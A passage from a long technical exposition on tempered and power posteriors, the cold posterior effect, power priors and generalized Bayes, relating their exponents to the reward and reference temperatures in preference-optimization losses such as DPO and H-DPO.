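*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) works out the same case for Gaussian process regression, which puts a Gaussian prior on a whole function. Tempering the posterior leaves its mean unchanged and multiplies its variance by T. Ordinary Bayesian inference with the prior variance and the noise variance both multiplied by T gives the same posterior, so cooling is equivalent to assuming less noisy data and a tighter prior.

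The equivalence fails for data with a few discrete outcomes, such as labels. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) proves that a power posterior is an ordinary posterior with the same prior only if the powered likelihood, summed over all possible data, gives the same total for every θ. This condition holds for Gaussian data with known noise. It fails for yes-no labels because the squared probabilities sum to 0.68 when a model predicts 80% and 20%, but to 0.5 when it predicts 50/50.

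Zhang shows that tempered posteriors are still valid Bayesian posteriors for other combinations of likelihood and prior. The two results are compatible because the varying total can be moved into the prior. At η = 2, dividing by the total of 0.68 turns the 80/20 prediction into a proper 94/6 prediction. The prior is then multiplied by 0.68, and factors like this one give more weight to values of θ that make confident predictions. This new prior depends on which inputs the dataset contains and how many there are, so it is hard to interpret as a belief held beforehand.

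### Updating with a loss in place of a likelihood

Exponents on a likelihood also appear in generalized Bayes, the loss-based updating of Bissiri and colleagues. Its posterior minimizes the expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior, and is therefore proportional to exp(−l) · π, where l is the loss and π is the prior. An analyst can use it to form beliefs about a population's median, for instance, without modeling how the data arose.

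A coherence condition explains the choice of the KL divergence. If ψ(l, π) is the result of updating the prior π with the loss l, they require

ψ(l₂, ψ(l₁, π)) = ψ(l₁ + l₂, π).

Bissiri and colleagues require the posterior to be the same whether two observations arrive together or one after the other. They prove that the measure of distance from the prior must then be the KL divergence. With the loss −log f(x; θ), where f is a probability model for the data, the update is Bayes' rule.

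Coherence does not fix the scale of the loss. Replacing l by ηl gives exp(−ηl₁) · exp(−ηl₂) · π for two observations, whether they are used one at a time in either order or together, so every η satisfies coherence. In ordinary Bayes, the probability model sets the scale. A squared error has no probability model to set its scale, and measuring in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose the weight without requiring any of them. Similarly, the Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of r through the raters' choices, but no probability model determines how strongly r should affect the choice of a response, so β remains free in π*.

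Coherence in this sense is also weaker than the coherence of ordinary Bayes. McAlinn and Takanashi distinguish a belief posterior, which gives conditional beliefs under a joint probability model, from a decision posterior, which is a rule for choosing at random among actions. The prior in a decision posterior is a "baseline rule" and need not represent a belief. π* fits the description of a decision posterior better than that of a belief posterior, since a policy chooses its responses at random, starting from a default.

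McAlinn and Takanashi also prove that someone who ranks randomized rules by expected utility never needs to randomize, because some single action is always at least as good. Expected utility is linear in the action probabilities, just as win rate was linear in the response probabilities, which made single-response policies optimal. To justify a spread-out posterior, one must also value closeness to the baseline. Within a broad family of divergences, they find that only KL keeps independent subproblems separate. They warn that this argument does not apply to losses that do not split into independent parts, such as ranking losses.

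Unequal exponents in a preference loss still preserve that separation, because raising a product to a power raises each factor to that power. But they violate a more basic assumption of the theorem, that the penalty is zero when the policy stays at the baseline. When a ≠ b, the penalty is smallest at the tempered reference instead of at π_ref.

### What happens to a powered prior when data arrive in batches

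Suppose each update raises the current distribution to the power ρ before adding the new loss. After two batches the result is

[π^ρ · exp(−ηl₁)]^ρ · exp(−ηl₂) = π^(ρ²) · exp(−ρηl₁) · exp(−ηl₂),

while a single update with both batches gives π^ρ · exp(−η(l₁ + l₂)). For a general prior and general losses, the two agree only if ρ = 1. A rule that re-tempers the prior at every step is therefore incoherent. With ρ = 0.5, three batches leave the original prior with exponent 1/8 and the first batch with a quarter of the weight of the last.

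In the Gaussian example, processing the three observations one at a time with ρ = 0.5 gives a final precision of 1.875, compared with 3.5 for a single batch. More data would not help much, since the precision cannot exceed 2. Such forgetting might suit a quantity that drifts, but not a constant one.

Updating stays coherent if the exponent applies only once, to the initial prior, because later updates then use the ordinary rule and π^ρ is a different starting point. Likewise, with cold posteriors, cooling the finished posterior once is harmless, but cooling after every batch multiplies the weight of the early data each time.

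A preference loss with a fixed reference applies the exponent once. Training in rounds, with each new policy as the next reference, reapplies it. If every round reaches its target, ten rounds of H-DPO at α = 0.9 raise the original reference to the power 2.9. When a > b, the original reference fades away. With the same reward in every round, a policy that no longer changes must satisfy π ∝ π^(b/a) · exp(r/a), so

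π ∝ exp(r/(a − b)).

The reference drops out of this limit, although every round used it, so the usual problem with flat priors over text returns even though b is never zero. When a = b, the original reference keeps an exponent of 1 while the reward accumulates, as in the moving references described earlier.

### Power priors and old data

Biostatisticians temper priors for a practical reason. A new clinical trial often resembles an older one, and the older data are useful but perhaps not fully comparable. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, propose the power prior

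π(θ | D₀, δ) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^δ · π₀(θ), with 0 ≤ δ ≤ 1,

where D₀ is the old data and π₀ is the initial prior, the one from before any data. (They write a₀ for δ.) At δ = 0 the old data have no effect, and at δ = 1 they count as much as new data. The exponent leaves π₀ alone.

One of their examples is a trial of the AIDS drug AZT with 183 patients, which followed an earlier trial with 823. They gave δ a prior distribution and tried several versions of that prior. When the posterior mean of δ was 0.02, the earlier trial counted as about 16 patients, and the estimated treatment effect was −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 0.57. When the mean was 0.53, the earlier trial counted as about 436 patients, and the estimate was −0.36, with an interval from −0.72 to −0.01. Only this version, which gave the earlier trial the most weight, had an interval that excluded zero, so the conclusion about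 the drug depended on how heavily the earlier trial was discounted.

One might expect the data to reveal the right δ, and in particular to push it towards 1 when the two studies agree. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that this does not happen, however much data there is. A formula from Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, gives a benchmark. For a model with d parameters, N₀ old observations and an average KL divergence K per observation between the old and new distributions, the best exponent for predicting the new data is approximately

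δ* = d/(2N₀K + d).

The old data then count as δ*N₀ observations, which can never exceed d/(2K). Suppose an old coin landed heads 50% of the time and a new one lands heads 60% of the time. K is about 0.02, so the old flips are worth at most 24 or 25 new ones, even if there are millions of them. For 1,000 old flips, δ* is about 0.024. The exact value hardly matters, because doubling it raises log-loss by only about 0.15 units per parameter. At full weight, log-loss would be about 18.5 units higher than at the optimum, and Reznik notes that giving a large mismatched study full weight can be far worse than using no old data.

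#### Is a tempered reference a power prior?

A power prior discounts evidence about parameters, while tempering the reference policy flattens a distribution over outputs. The two look alike because the reference policy also comes from earlier data, which b/a seems to discount. Suppose 1,000 old flips of another coin gave 600 heads, and the initial prior is flat. A power prior with δ = 0.1 counts the old flips as 60 heads in 100. The estimate stays at about 60%, but new flips move it more easily. After 40 heads in 100 new flips, it falls to 50%, compared with 58% at δ = 1. Tempering the fitted coin itself with ρ = 0.1 changes its probability of heads from 60% to 51% before any new flip.

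A power prior thus lowers confidence in what was learned from the old data, whereas tempering the reference changes what was learned, which for text includes grammar and a sensible length. Discounting the reference's training text would not have the same effect, because multiplying a training loss by 0.1 does not move its minimum.

A closer counterpart adds the old text's negative log-likelihood, weighted by δ, to a preference loss. EXPO, the method of Hu and colleagues, is close to this. Its penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π) equals, up to a constant, the average negative log-likelihood of responses drawn from the reference, so those responses serve as the old data.

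Tempering the reference also resembles a power prior more closely when the reference has already gone through preference training. If π_ref ∝ π₀ · exp(r₀/β), then tempering gives π_ref^ρ ∝ π₀^ρ · exp(ρr₀/β). The exponent discounts the earlier preferences, as a power prior would, but it also flattens the original model π₀, which a power prior would leave unchanged.

*Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, an analysis of two cancer trials, rules out an exponent above 1 for old data, on the ground that they should not outweigh new data. The new data in a power prior have exponent 1, so the relevant comparison is the ratio ρ/η, which in a preference loss is b. At the usual b = 0.1, the reference's exponent is a tenth of the reward's, even when H-DPO with α below 1 raises the reference to a power above 1.

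### The cold posterior effect

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions of many networks drawn from that distribution. If the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact, the ordinary posterior (T = 1) should predict best on average. But Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that it performs poorly in image classification and that colder posteriors do much better (recounted in Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024, *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*). This cold posterior effect suggests that some part of the model or the computation is wrong.

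Adlam and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect to a wrong assumption about noise. In a simulated regression with a noise level of 0.1, T = 1 was best when the model assumed the correct level. The best temperature was below 1 when the model assumed a level of 1, and above 1 when it assumed 0.01. They argue that common priors imply far more label noise than clean benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, contain. They also found the effect in a Gaussian process classifier, so it does not require a finite neural network.

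Aitchison attributes the clean labels to curation. Suppose S people label each image and the dataset keeps only the images on which they all agree. If each person gives a label with probability p, all S give it with probability p^S, which is the likelihood in a power posterior with η = S. The total of 0.68 in the 80/20 example is the probability that two labelers agree.

Several tests support this account. Aitchison used galaxy images with about 50 classifications each. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the images with the most agreement, but by only about 20% on a random selection. On CIFAR-10, replacing single labels with labels from about 50 people almost removed the effect, and adding label noise eventually reversed it. In simulations, however, cooling helped only when the test data also excluded the disputed cases, and the best temperature was close to 1 when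 the test data included them. Part of the gain therefore comes from test sets that are as unambiguous as the training sets.

Data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image, is a strong rival explanation. The usual way of coding augmentation undercounts the data, and cooling restores their weight. Marek and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Izmailov and colleagues repeated the original experiments without augmentation. That result is hard to reconcile with curation as the main cause, since the same curated images remained. But augmentation cannot be the full explanation either, because the effect persisted when Nabarro and colleagues built augmentation into the model properly.

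Zhang proves more generally that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data too loosely. Noise assumptions, curation and augmentation are then different ways to cause underfitting, but the result does not show which one matters in a given network.

One reason to blame the prior is that the cold posterior effect grows as the dataset shrinks and the prior gains influence, as Noci and colleagues found. But when Marek and colleagues varied the width of a Gaussian prior over a network's weights, the trained network's confidence barely changed and depended mainly on temperature. With a prior that directly rewards confident predictions on the training images, the posterior at T = 1 nearly matched the cold posterior. So a prior can replace cooling, but it has to act on the network's predictions.

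*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares four families of priors over weights and seven methods of approximating the posterior, on three image datasets without augmentation. The prior family made little difference to the cold posterior effect, which was strong for methods that treat every weight as an independent Gaussian and weaker for methods that train a group of interacting networks. Cooling may therefore partly correct approximation errors. Cheng and colleagues held each prior's settings fixed and did not test priors over predictions, so their result does not contradict that of Marek and colleagues. They also cooled the prior and the likelihood together, so the prior's width changed with the temperature. By Aitchison's identity, a run with a Gaussian prior at T = 0.01 is equivalent to one with η = 100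 and a prior variance 100 times smaller.

The effect also occurs outside image tasks. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures in Bayesian Q-learning, where a network learns to predict the future reward of each action in a game, and colder posteriors performed better. This setting involves no human labellers, so their curation cannot explain the result.

The cold posterior effect concerns a distribution over network weights, and the user averages the predictions of the networks. Global tempering changes the distribution of responses, so none of this is evidence for sharpening a language model's target. A sharper distribution over weights can even produce more varied responses if the networks it favours are less certain.

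Aitchison's curation argument has a direct counterpart in preference data. Suppose a dataset keeps only pairs on which S independent raters agree. If each rater prefers one response with probability p, the odds for that response in the filtered data are p^S to (1 − p)^S. With three raters, an 80/20 preference becomes 64 to 1, or 98.5%. The Bradley-Terry model still fits, but the filter has tempered the reward by multiplying every reward difference by S. Training on the filtered data at a given β therefore has the same target as training on the unfiltered data at β/S.

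## What power posteriors do under misspecification, and what carries over

When a model is misspecified, raising the likelihood to a power below 1 can correct some of the posterior's faults. Whether this also works for a preference loss depends on what the exponent is applied to.

### The right centre with the wrong width

Let g be the distribution that generated the data and p_θ the model. As the sample grows, the posterior normally concentrates on θ†, the parameter that minimizes KL(g ‖ p_θ). This parameter also maximizes the expected log-likelihood, so maximum likelihood converges to it too. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that more data weaken the influence of a bad prior but generally do not correct a wrong model.

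Sometimes θ† is still the right answer. Wu and Martin explain in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) that a model from an exponential family, such as a Gaussian, recovers the true mean of the data even if the rest of the model distribution's shape is wrong. If the goal is the median of a skewed population, a Gaussian model still gives the mean, whatever the exponent on the likelihood. Zafar and Nicholls write in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) that the exponent affects only how fast the posterior concentrates around θ†.

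Misspecification can also give the posterior the wrong width. For a single parameter, let H be the average curvature of −log p_θ at θ†, and Λ the variance of its slope there. In large samples the posterior has variance 1/(nH), but the estimate varies between datasets with variance given by the sandwich formula, Λ/(nH²). The two variances agree when the model is correct, because then H = Λ.

Suppose a model assumes noise of variance 1, but the true variance is 4. With 100 observations and a flat prior, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.2. A 95% interval then contains the true mean only 67% of the time. Here H = 1 and Λ = 4. A power posterior has variance 1/(ηnH), which matches the sandwich formula at η = H/Λ = 0.25. Different parameters can need different values of η, so a single exponent cannot in general correct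 them all, as Jewson notes.

### A regression that ordinary Bayes gets wrong

The centre can also be wrong, at least for a long time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show this with data that contain no outliers. Each data point in their main experiment depends on a coin toss. On one side of the coin, the covariates are independent standard Gaussians and the outcome is

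Y = 0.1 · (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise of variance 1/20.

On the other side, all covariates and the outcome are exactly zero. These easy points lie precisely on the correct regression function.

The candidate models use the first p covariates, with p from 0 to 50. Their only false assumption is that the noise variance is the same everywhere. Among the distributions in these models, the one closest to the truth in KL divergence uses the four relevant covariates with their true coefficients and a variance of 1/40, the average over both kinds of points. It also gives the best predictions in squared error. The prior favours small models, so this distribution seems easy to find.

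Ordinary Bayes nevertheless put most of its posterior weight on models with many useless covariates. Its predictions were poor and overconfident. It eventually recovered, but allowing 100 covariates instead of 50 delayed the recovery. When the noise really was constant, it did very well with either number of covariates.

Grünwald and van Ommen repaired the failure with a smaller η, chosen by SafeBayes, a selection rule based on sequential prediction. The repaired posterior needed about twice as many points as on the correct-model data, as expected when half the points carry little information. In a version with polynomials, 100 data points and a true regression function of zero, SafeBayes gave η ≈ 0.4. Throwing away the easy points and using ordinary Bayes on the rest also worked well.

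Grünwald and van Ommen describe their design as "evilly chosen", and they do not prove that ordinary Bayes would fail forever with infinitely many covariates. The overfitting was smaller when the easy points also had some noise. But De Heide, whose results they report, found the same overfitting in daily temperatures at Seattle airport and in London air pollution data.

### How a mixture of bad models predicts well

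The failure looks paradoxical because of a general result by Barron. Even if the model is wrong, the Bayesian predictive distribution, which averages the model's members by their posterior weights, has on average a log-loss (minus the log of the probability density given to each outcome) at most slightly worse than that of the best single member. A posterior that puts most of its weight on bad members would seem unable to predict this well.

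The predictive distribution averages bell curves with different centres, so it need not be a bell curve itself and can lie outside the model. At an easy point, every covariate is zero and only the intercept matters, so the overfitted regressions nearly agree there but disagree away from the origin. Their average is therefore narrow at the origin and wide elsewhere, like the real noise, whereas each regression in the model has the same width everywhere. The average has so much lower log-loss on the easy points that it beats the best single regression in the model.

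Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, the mixture was so far ahead after about 90 data points that the probability of such a large lead under the model and prior was below e^(−30), or less than one in ten trillion. Ordinary Bayes was doing fine on log-loss, but squared error and the estimate of the model's accuracy suffered.

The effect of η comes down to one quantity. For each θ, define

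A_θ(η) = E_g[ (p_θ/p_θ†)^η ],

the average powered likelihood ratio between θ and the best parameter. With n independent observations the expected ratio is A_θ(η)^n. If A is at most 1 for every θ, the expected weight of the wrong parameters relative to θ† cannot grow. If A exceeds 1, each wrong parameter has a small chance of an enormous ratio, and a model with many covariates offers many such chances.

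When g belongs to the model, A_θ(1) = 1 for every θ, provided all the distributions share the same support. Misspecification can push it higher. Take a fair coin and a model that contains only two coins, with 60% and 25% heads. The 60% coin is closer to the truth. For the other one,

A(1) = ½ · (0.25/0.6) + ½ · (0.75/0.4) ≈ 1.15,

but A(0.4) ≈ 0.995, and A falls below 1 at about η = 0.44. With only two candidates, ordinary Bayes still settles on the 60% coin, since the typical ratio shrinks even while the average grows. Large models are where the average becomes dangerous.

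Grünwald and van Ommen use this quantity to reinterpret the power posterior. If A ≤ 1 for every θ, then g · (p_θ/p_θ†)^η defines a new model, with any missing probability assigned to an outcome that never occurs. The new model is correct because θ† corresponds exactly to g. The power posterior is the ordinary posterior of this new model, so the usual consistency results apply.

For parameters near θ†, expanding A to second order gives the condition η ≤ H/Λ, the same ratio that corrected the width. In the main experiment this ratio is 1 for the intercept, 0.5 for the slopes and 0.4 for the logarithm of the noise level. The strictest limit, 0.4, equals the value SafeBayes chose in the polynomial version, though that may be partly luck, because SafeBayes doesn't compute H/Λ. For distributions with extremely small variance, A exceeds 1 at every positive η, because their density at the easy points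 is unbounded. Grünwald and van Ommen say in a footnote that the argument still holds, with modifications, when no positive η meets the condition.

### Fractional posteriors

A fractional posterior is a power posterior with η below 1. Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, prove that it concentrates around θ† under a condition on the prior alone. Roughly, the prior must give probability at least exp(−nε²) to the parameters whose log-likelihood per observation is within about ε² of the best. The posterior then puts nearly all its weight on parameters with

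−log A_θ(η) ≤ C · ε²,

where C is a moderate constant. For a smooth model with d parameters, ε² is of the order of d · log(n)/n.

The proof writes the posterior weight of a set of parameters as a fraction. The numerator is the prior-weighted sum of powered likelihood ratios over the set. Its expectation is the prior-weighted sum of A_θ(η)^n, which is tiny for parameters that violate the bound. The condition on the prior keeps the denominator from being equally tiny. The proof requires no limit on the size or complexity of the model.

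For a correct model, A_θ(η) is below 1 whenever η is below 1 and p_θ differs from the true distribution, so even η = 0.99 suffices in principle. At η = 1, every A_θ equals 1, so the left-hand side of the bound is zero and the bound excludes nothing. Ordinary posteriors therefore need additional conditions, and Bhattacharya and colleagues give a counterexample in which those conditions don't hold.

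When the model is wrong, the argument works only if A stays below 1. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that this holds for every η below 1 when the model is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its distributions. The regression model is not convex, which is why an η of 0.99 would not have been enough there.

A small η weakens the guarantee. As η approaches 0, −log A_θ(η) is approximately η times the excess KL divergence of p_θ, so the bound on that excess becomes Cε²/η. At η = 0.4, the guarantee is about as good as the one for 40% of the data. *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives a variation for correct models in which a similar effect appears in the condition on the prior. The condition requires a probability of at least exp(−nηε²), so a smaller η requires a larger ε for the same prior.

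### Coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson choose an exponent that shrinks as data accumulate. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the event that ideal data from the model would have looked similar to the observed data, instead of exactly the same. If the allowed KL distance is random, with an exponential distribution of rate c, the result is approximately a power posterior with

η = c/(c + n).

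A Gaussian model with unknown mean θ and variance 1 shows where the formula comes from. The mean of n ideal observations varies around θ with variance 1/n. Allowing the observed mean to differ from the ideal mean adds a variance of 1/c. The observed mean then has a total variance of 1/n + 1/c around θ, so its precision is nc/(n + c), or n times the exponent above.

The total weight of the data, ηn, never exceeds c. With c = 100, a sample of 100 counts as 50 observations, and a sample of 10,000 counts as 99. The coarsened posterior therefore keeps a minimum width however large the sample, unlike a fractional posterior with constant η. This makes sense if the model is only approximately right, because beyond some point additional data mostly measure the model's error more precisely.

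### When η stops mattering for prediction

Predictions are less sensitive to η than posteriors are. McLatchie and colleagues proved in 2025 that for bounded η, the predictive distribution approaches the one obtained by plugging in the maximum likelihood estimate (recounted in Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025, *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*). All such values of η therefore give almost equally good predictions in large samples.

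Lee and colleagues work through a Gaussian example. With a standard Gaussian prior on the mean and an assumed noise variance of 1, the formulas give these values.

| n | η | Weight on the sample mean | Posterior variance | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 1.091 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
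| 100,000 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.00001 | 1.000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.0001 | 1.000 |

The posterior variance at η = 0.1 remains about ten times as large as at η = 1, so the choice of η still affects intervals around the parameter. But most of the predictive variance comes from the noise in a single new observation, which η doesn't change.

The regression experiment is consistent with this result because it used sample sizes at which the posterior had not yet concentrated. With a fixed number of covariates, ordinary Bayes eventually recovered. A flexible model can therefore need a very large sample before the result applies. The result also doesn't apply to an exponent that shrinks like c/n, because the posterior then never concentrates.

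If no η can improve the large-sample predictions of a wrong model, one can put the exponent somewhere else. Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, use the ordinary posterior but raise the model's density for the new observation to a power:

f(y) ∝ ∫ p_θ(y)^η · posterior(θ) dθ.

Once the posterior has concentrated, this predictive distribution is approximately p_θ†(y)^η, normalized, and the exponent's effect does not shrink as more data arrive. For a Gaussian, η = 0.5 doubles the variance. Wu and Martin use this to widen distributions whose tails are too thin.

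### The reward term does not grow with the data

The temperature in a preference loss resembles this last exponent, because the target π* ∝ π_ref^(b/a) · exp(r/a) is a distribution over outputs and its exponents act on their probabilities.

The 80/20 example shows the difference most clearly, with a reference that gives both responses 50%. A posterior for the share of raters who prefer A has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points after 100 labels and 0.4 points after 10,000. If the observed share stays at 80%, the DPO target at β = 0.5 gives A a probability of 94% in both cases. More labels make that 94% more reliable but don't move it towards 80% or 100%.

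| | Power posterior | Target of a preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution over | Parameters | Responses |
| Starting distribution | Prior beliefs | Reference policy, raised to b/a |
| Data term | η times a sum of n log-likelihoods | r/a, with r estimated from the data |
| Effect of more data | The distribution narrows | The estimate of r improves |
| Exponent in large samples | Little effect on predictions | Full effect on outputs |

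The concentration theorems hold as n goes to infinity, and the target has no equivalent of n. The closest is 1/a, since the target concentrates on the response with the highest estimated reward as a goes to 0 with a = b. But the theorems rely on independent observations, whose independent errors average out. Dividing a reward by a small a magnifies its errors instead. If the estimated reward difference between two responses is off by 0.1, the odds are off by a factor of 2.7 at a = 0.1 and about 22,000 at a = 0.01.

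π* is closer in form to a coarsened posterior than to a fractional one. On Korbak and colleagues' reading, exp(r/β) counts the same evidence 1/β times, and 1/β stays the same as the dataset grows, much as c limits the total weight in the coarsened posterior. But Miller and Dunson's c expresses how far the model might be from the truth, while developers usually choose β to control how far a policy moves from its reference.

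Despite McLatchie and colleagues' result, the choice of β still matters when the preference dataset is large.

### Posteriors over rewards and policies

The theorems do apply to a posterior over the parameters φ of a reward function:

p(φ | data) ∝ prior(φ) · ∏ σ(r_φ(y_w) − r_φ(y_l))^η.

Here the product runs over n preference pairs, and under the usual conditions the posterior narrows around the KL-closest reward as n grows. Each φ has its own target, π_ref^(b/a) · exp(r_φ/a), so there are two separate kinds of temperature. The exponent η sets how much weight the labels get, and a and b determine the policy once the reward is known.

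We still have to turn the posterior over rewards into one policy. If we maximize the posterior average of J(π), only the posterior mean reward matters, because the objective is linear in the reward. The target is then the usual formula with that mean in place of r. Averaging the optimal policies for each possible reward gives a different target.

In the earlier 80/20 case, where the reference gives the majority's response a log-probability 12.5 lower than the other's, the DPO target at β = 0.1 gives the majority's response 80% probability. With 100 labels, the reward difference has a standard error of about 0.25, which becomes 2.5 in the policy's log-odds. Averaging the policies over plausible rewards gives about 68%, because many of those rewards put nearly all the probability on one response or the other. With 10,000 labels, the average is back to about 80%. Changing η changes how quickly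 the average approaches 80% as labels are added, but not the 80% itself, which depends on β and the reference.

A posterior can also cover the parameters of the policy. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (November 2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, define one as

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−nβ · G_n(w)) · φ(w),

where w are the network's weights, φ(w) is their prior, and G_n(w) estimates the regret, meaning the reward that the policy loses compared with the best possible one. Their β is an inverse temperature, so a larger value sharpens the distribution, unlike the β in DPO. The sample size n multiplies it, so halving β can be offset by doubling the number of recorded episodes.

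This posterior provably trades regret against complexity. In simplified form, the negative log posterior probability of a region of weights is, up to a constant, nβ times its regret plus λ · log(nβ), where n is the number of episodes and λ measures the complexity of the solutions there. Suppose a complex policy has 0.01 less regret than a simple one, and its λ is higher by 5. The posterior switches to the complex policy at about 4,200 episodes if β = 1 and at twice that number if β = 0.5, so lowering β delays the switch but does not prevent it.

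Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction by training an agent to find cheese in a grid. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region, where the cheese often was, and finally moved directly to the cheese. Regret dropped and estimated complexity rose at each transition. Elliott and colleagues use the posterior as an idealized description of training and did not sample from it in the experiment.

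### Is a reward power of 10 the opposite of robust?

The usual advice in robust statistics is to set η below 1 when the likelihood is unreliable. DPO's usual reward power is between 10 and 100, so preference optimization appears to do the opposite.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two exponents have different units. A statistician would apply η to the likelihood of the raters' labels. Because DPO has no prior on the parameters, doing so would only rescale the training loss and leave the target unchanged, so 1/β is not a value of η.

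Comparing total weights also reverses the order. A posterior from n = 10,000 observations at η = 0.5 gives the data a total weight of ηn = 5,000, far more than 10 or 100. Only the posterior has an n, so what counts as cautious depends on whether one looks at the exponent alone or multiplies it by n.

The reward has a natural unit, because under the Bradley-Terry model exp(r) reflects the choices of a single rater. As with the filtered datasets described earlier, a reward power of 10 multiplies the log-odds as much as keeping only pairs on which ten independent raters agree. Whether that is excessive depends on why raters disagree. If they make independent mistakes, ten raters are far more reliable than one, and a high power is a reasonable way to find the better response. If they share a bias, such as a liking for confident wrong answers, ten raters are no better than one, and a high power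 only makes the policy repeat the error more often. The statistician's worry carries over to this second case, although the recommended number does not.

### Whether to weaken the prior or the reward

In the supplementary material to their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen distinguish two causes of failure. Lowering η helps with hypercompression, but when the prior gives too little probability to the neighbourhood of the best parameter, the remedy is a better prior, and lowering η does not help.

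A reference policy can have the same defect. When it disfavours a response by 50 in log-probability, an 80/20 majority for that response outweighs the reference only if b is below log 4/50, or about 0.028. If the majority is right, lowering β from 0.1 to just below that value corrects the ranking, but it also raises the reward power from 10 to about 36, which magnifies every error in the reward elsewhere. Tempering only the reference, by lowering b alone, addresses the defect and leaves the reward power at 10.

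It is a crude remedy, though, because at a = 0.1 and b = 0.028 the reference power is 0.28, which is low enough to cause the length problems of a flattened reference. If better examples are available, fine-tuning the reference on them is safer because it raises the probability of good responses without also raising the probability of gibberish.

Now suppose the reward is wrong. In the 80/20 example with a 10% reference, raters might prefer A because it flatters them, although B is better. Raising β from 1 to 2 reduces A's probability from 31% to 18%, and β = 5 reduces it to 13%. Raising a alone to 2 would instead increase A's probability to 40%, because that weakens the reference too, and the reference is worth keeping here. Weakening the reward limits the damage but never gets A below the reference's 10%. It leaves the error in place, as an exponent does on a misspecified likelihood, and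 only different labels or a different loss can remove it.

If weakening one factor improves the results, that does not prove the factor was bad. Grünwald and van Ommen were surprised to find that a smaller η also helped in a ridge regression whose model was correct. The prior gave the coefficients about 1,000 times their actual variance, so it pulled them too weakly towards zero. Since the posterior mean of the coefficients depends only on the ratio of the two exponents, the smaller η acted as a stronger prior. The same ambiguity affects preference losses, where b alone determines the ranking. If increasing β improves the ranking, the reference needed more influence relative to the reward, which could be because the reward is poor or because the reference is good. New judgments from trusted raters, on pairs that r and log π_ref rank differently, would be more informative.

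## When the preference model is wrong or the data are finite

The target π* ∝ π_ref^(b/a) · exp(r/a) assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy can represent any distribution, and that labels are unlimited. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. If the preference model is wrong or the policy is restricted, much of the formula still holds, but another score replaces r and the exponents magnify that score's errors. If each pair has only one label, the loss has no finite optimum.

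### The best wrong fit

An unrestricted policy can give the implicit reward s = a · log π − b · log π_ref any values at all. Training it therefore amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model with scores s to the labels, and a and b have no effect on the fit. They matter only afterwards, when we solve for the policy:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(s(y)/a).

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, s equals r up to a constant. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive what DPO fits when it does not hold. They draw both responses in a pair independently from a sampling distribution μ. At the optimum, every response i satisfies

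Σ_j μ(j) · P(i preferred to j) = Σ_j μ(j) · σ(s(i) − s(j)).

The left-hand side is the average win rate of response i against opponents drawn from μ. The fit reproduces these averages, but not necessarily the preference on any particular pair.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. No rewards can produce these numbers, since the first and third would imply a 93% preference for A over C. The next table gives the solution to the condition for two sampling distributions, with a reference that gives all three responses equal probability.

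| Sampled responses (A, B, C) | Fitted preference for A over B | π*(A) at a = 1 | π*(A) at a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 46% | 40% | 19% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 56% | 48% | 92% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but when C is common in the data, B ranks first because it beats C easily. More labels of the same kind will not change this ranking. The choice of pairs shifts A's probability by 8 percentage points when the reward power a is 1, and by 73 points when a is 0.1.

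Chen, He and colleagues prove that the optimum is the same for every μ only if the Bradley-Terry model is true. If μ puts nearly all its weight on two responses, the fit has to match the preference between those two. A fit that is the same for every μ must therefore match every pair at once, which is what the Bradley-Terry model requires.

The condition also implies that the scores s rank responses by average win rate, because its right-hand side is the same increasing function of s(i) for every response. Identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO, uses the average win rate as the reward. DPO and IPO therefore rank responses identically when the reference is uniform, and the ranking theorems that Chen, He and colleagues prove for IPO carry over to DPO. No fixed μ puts the majority's favourite first for all possible preferences, although for any given preferences some μ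 does. Every μ gives the right order if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as the other two.

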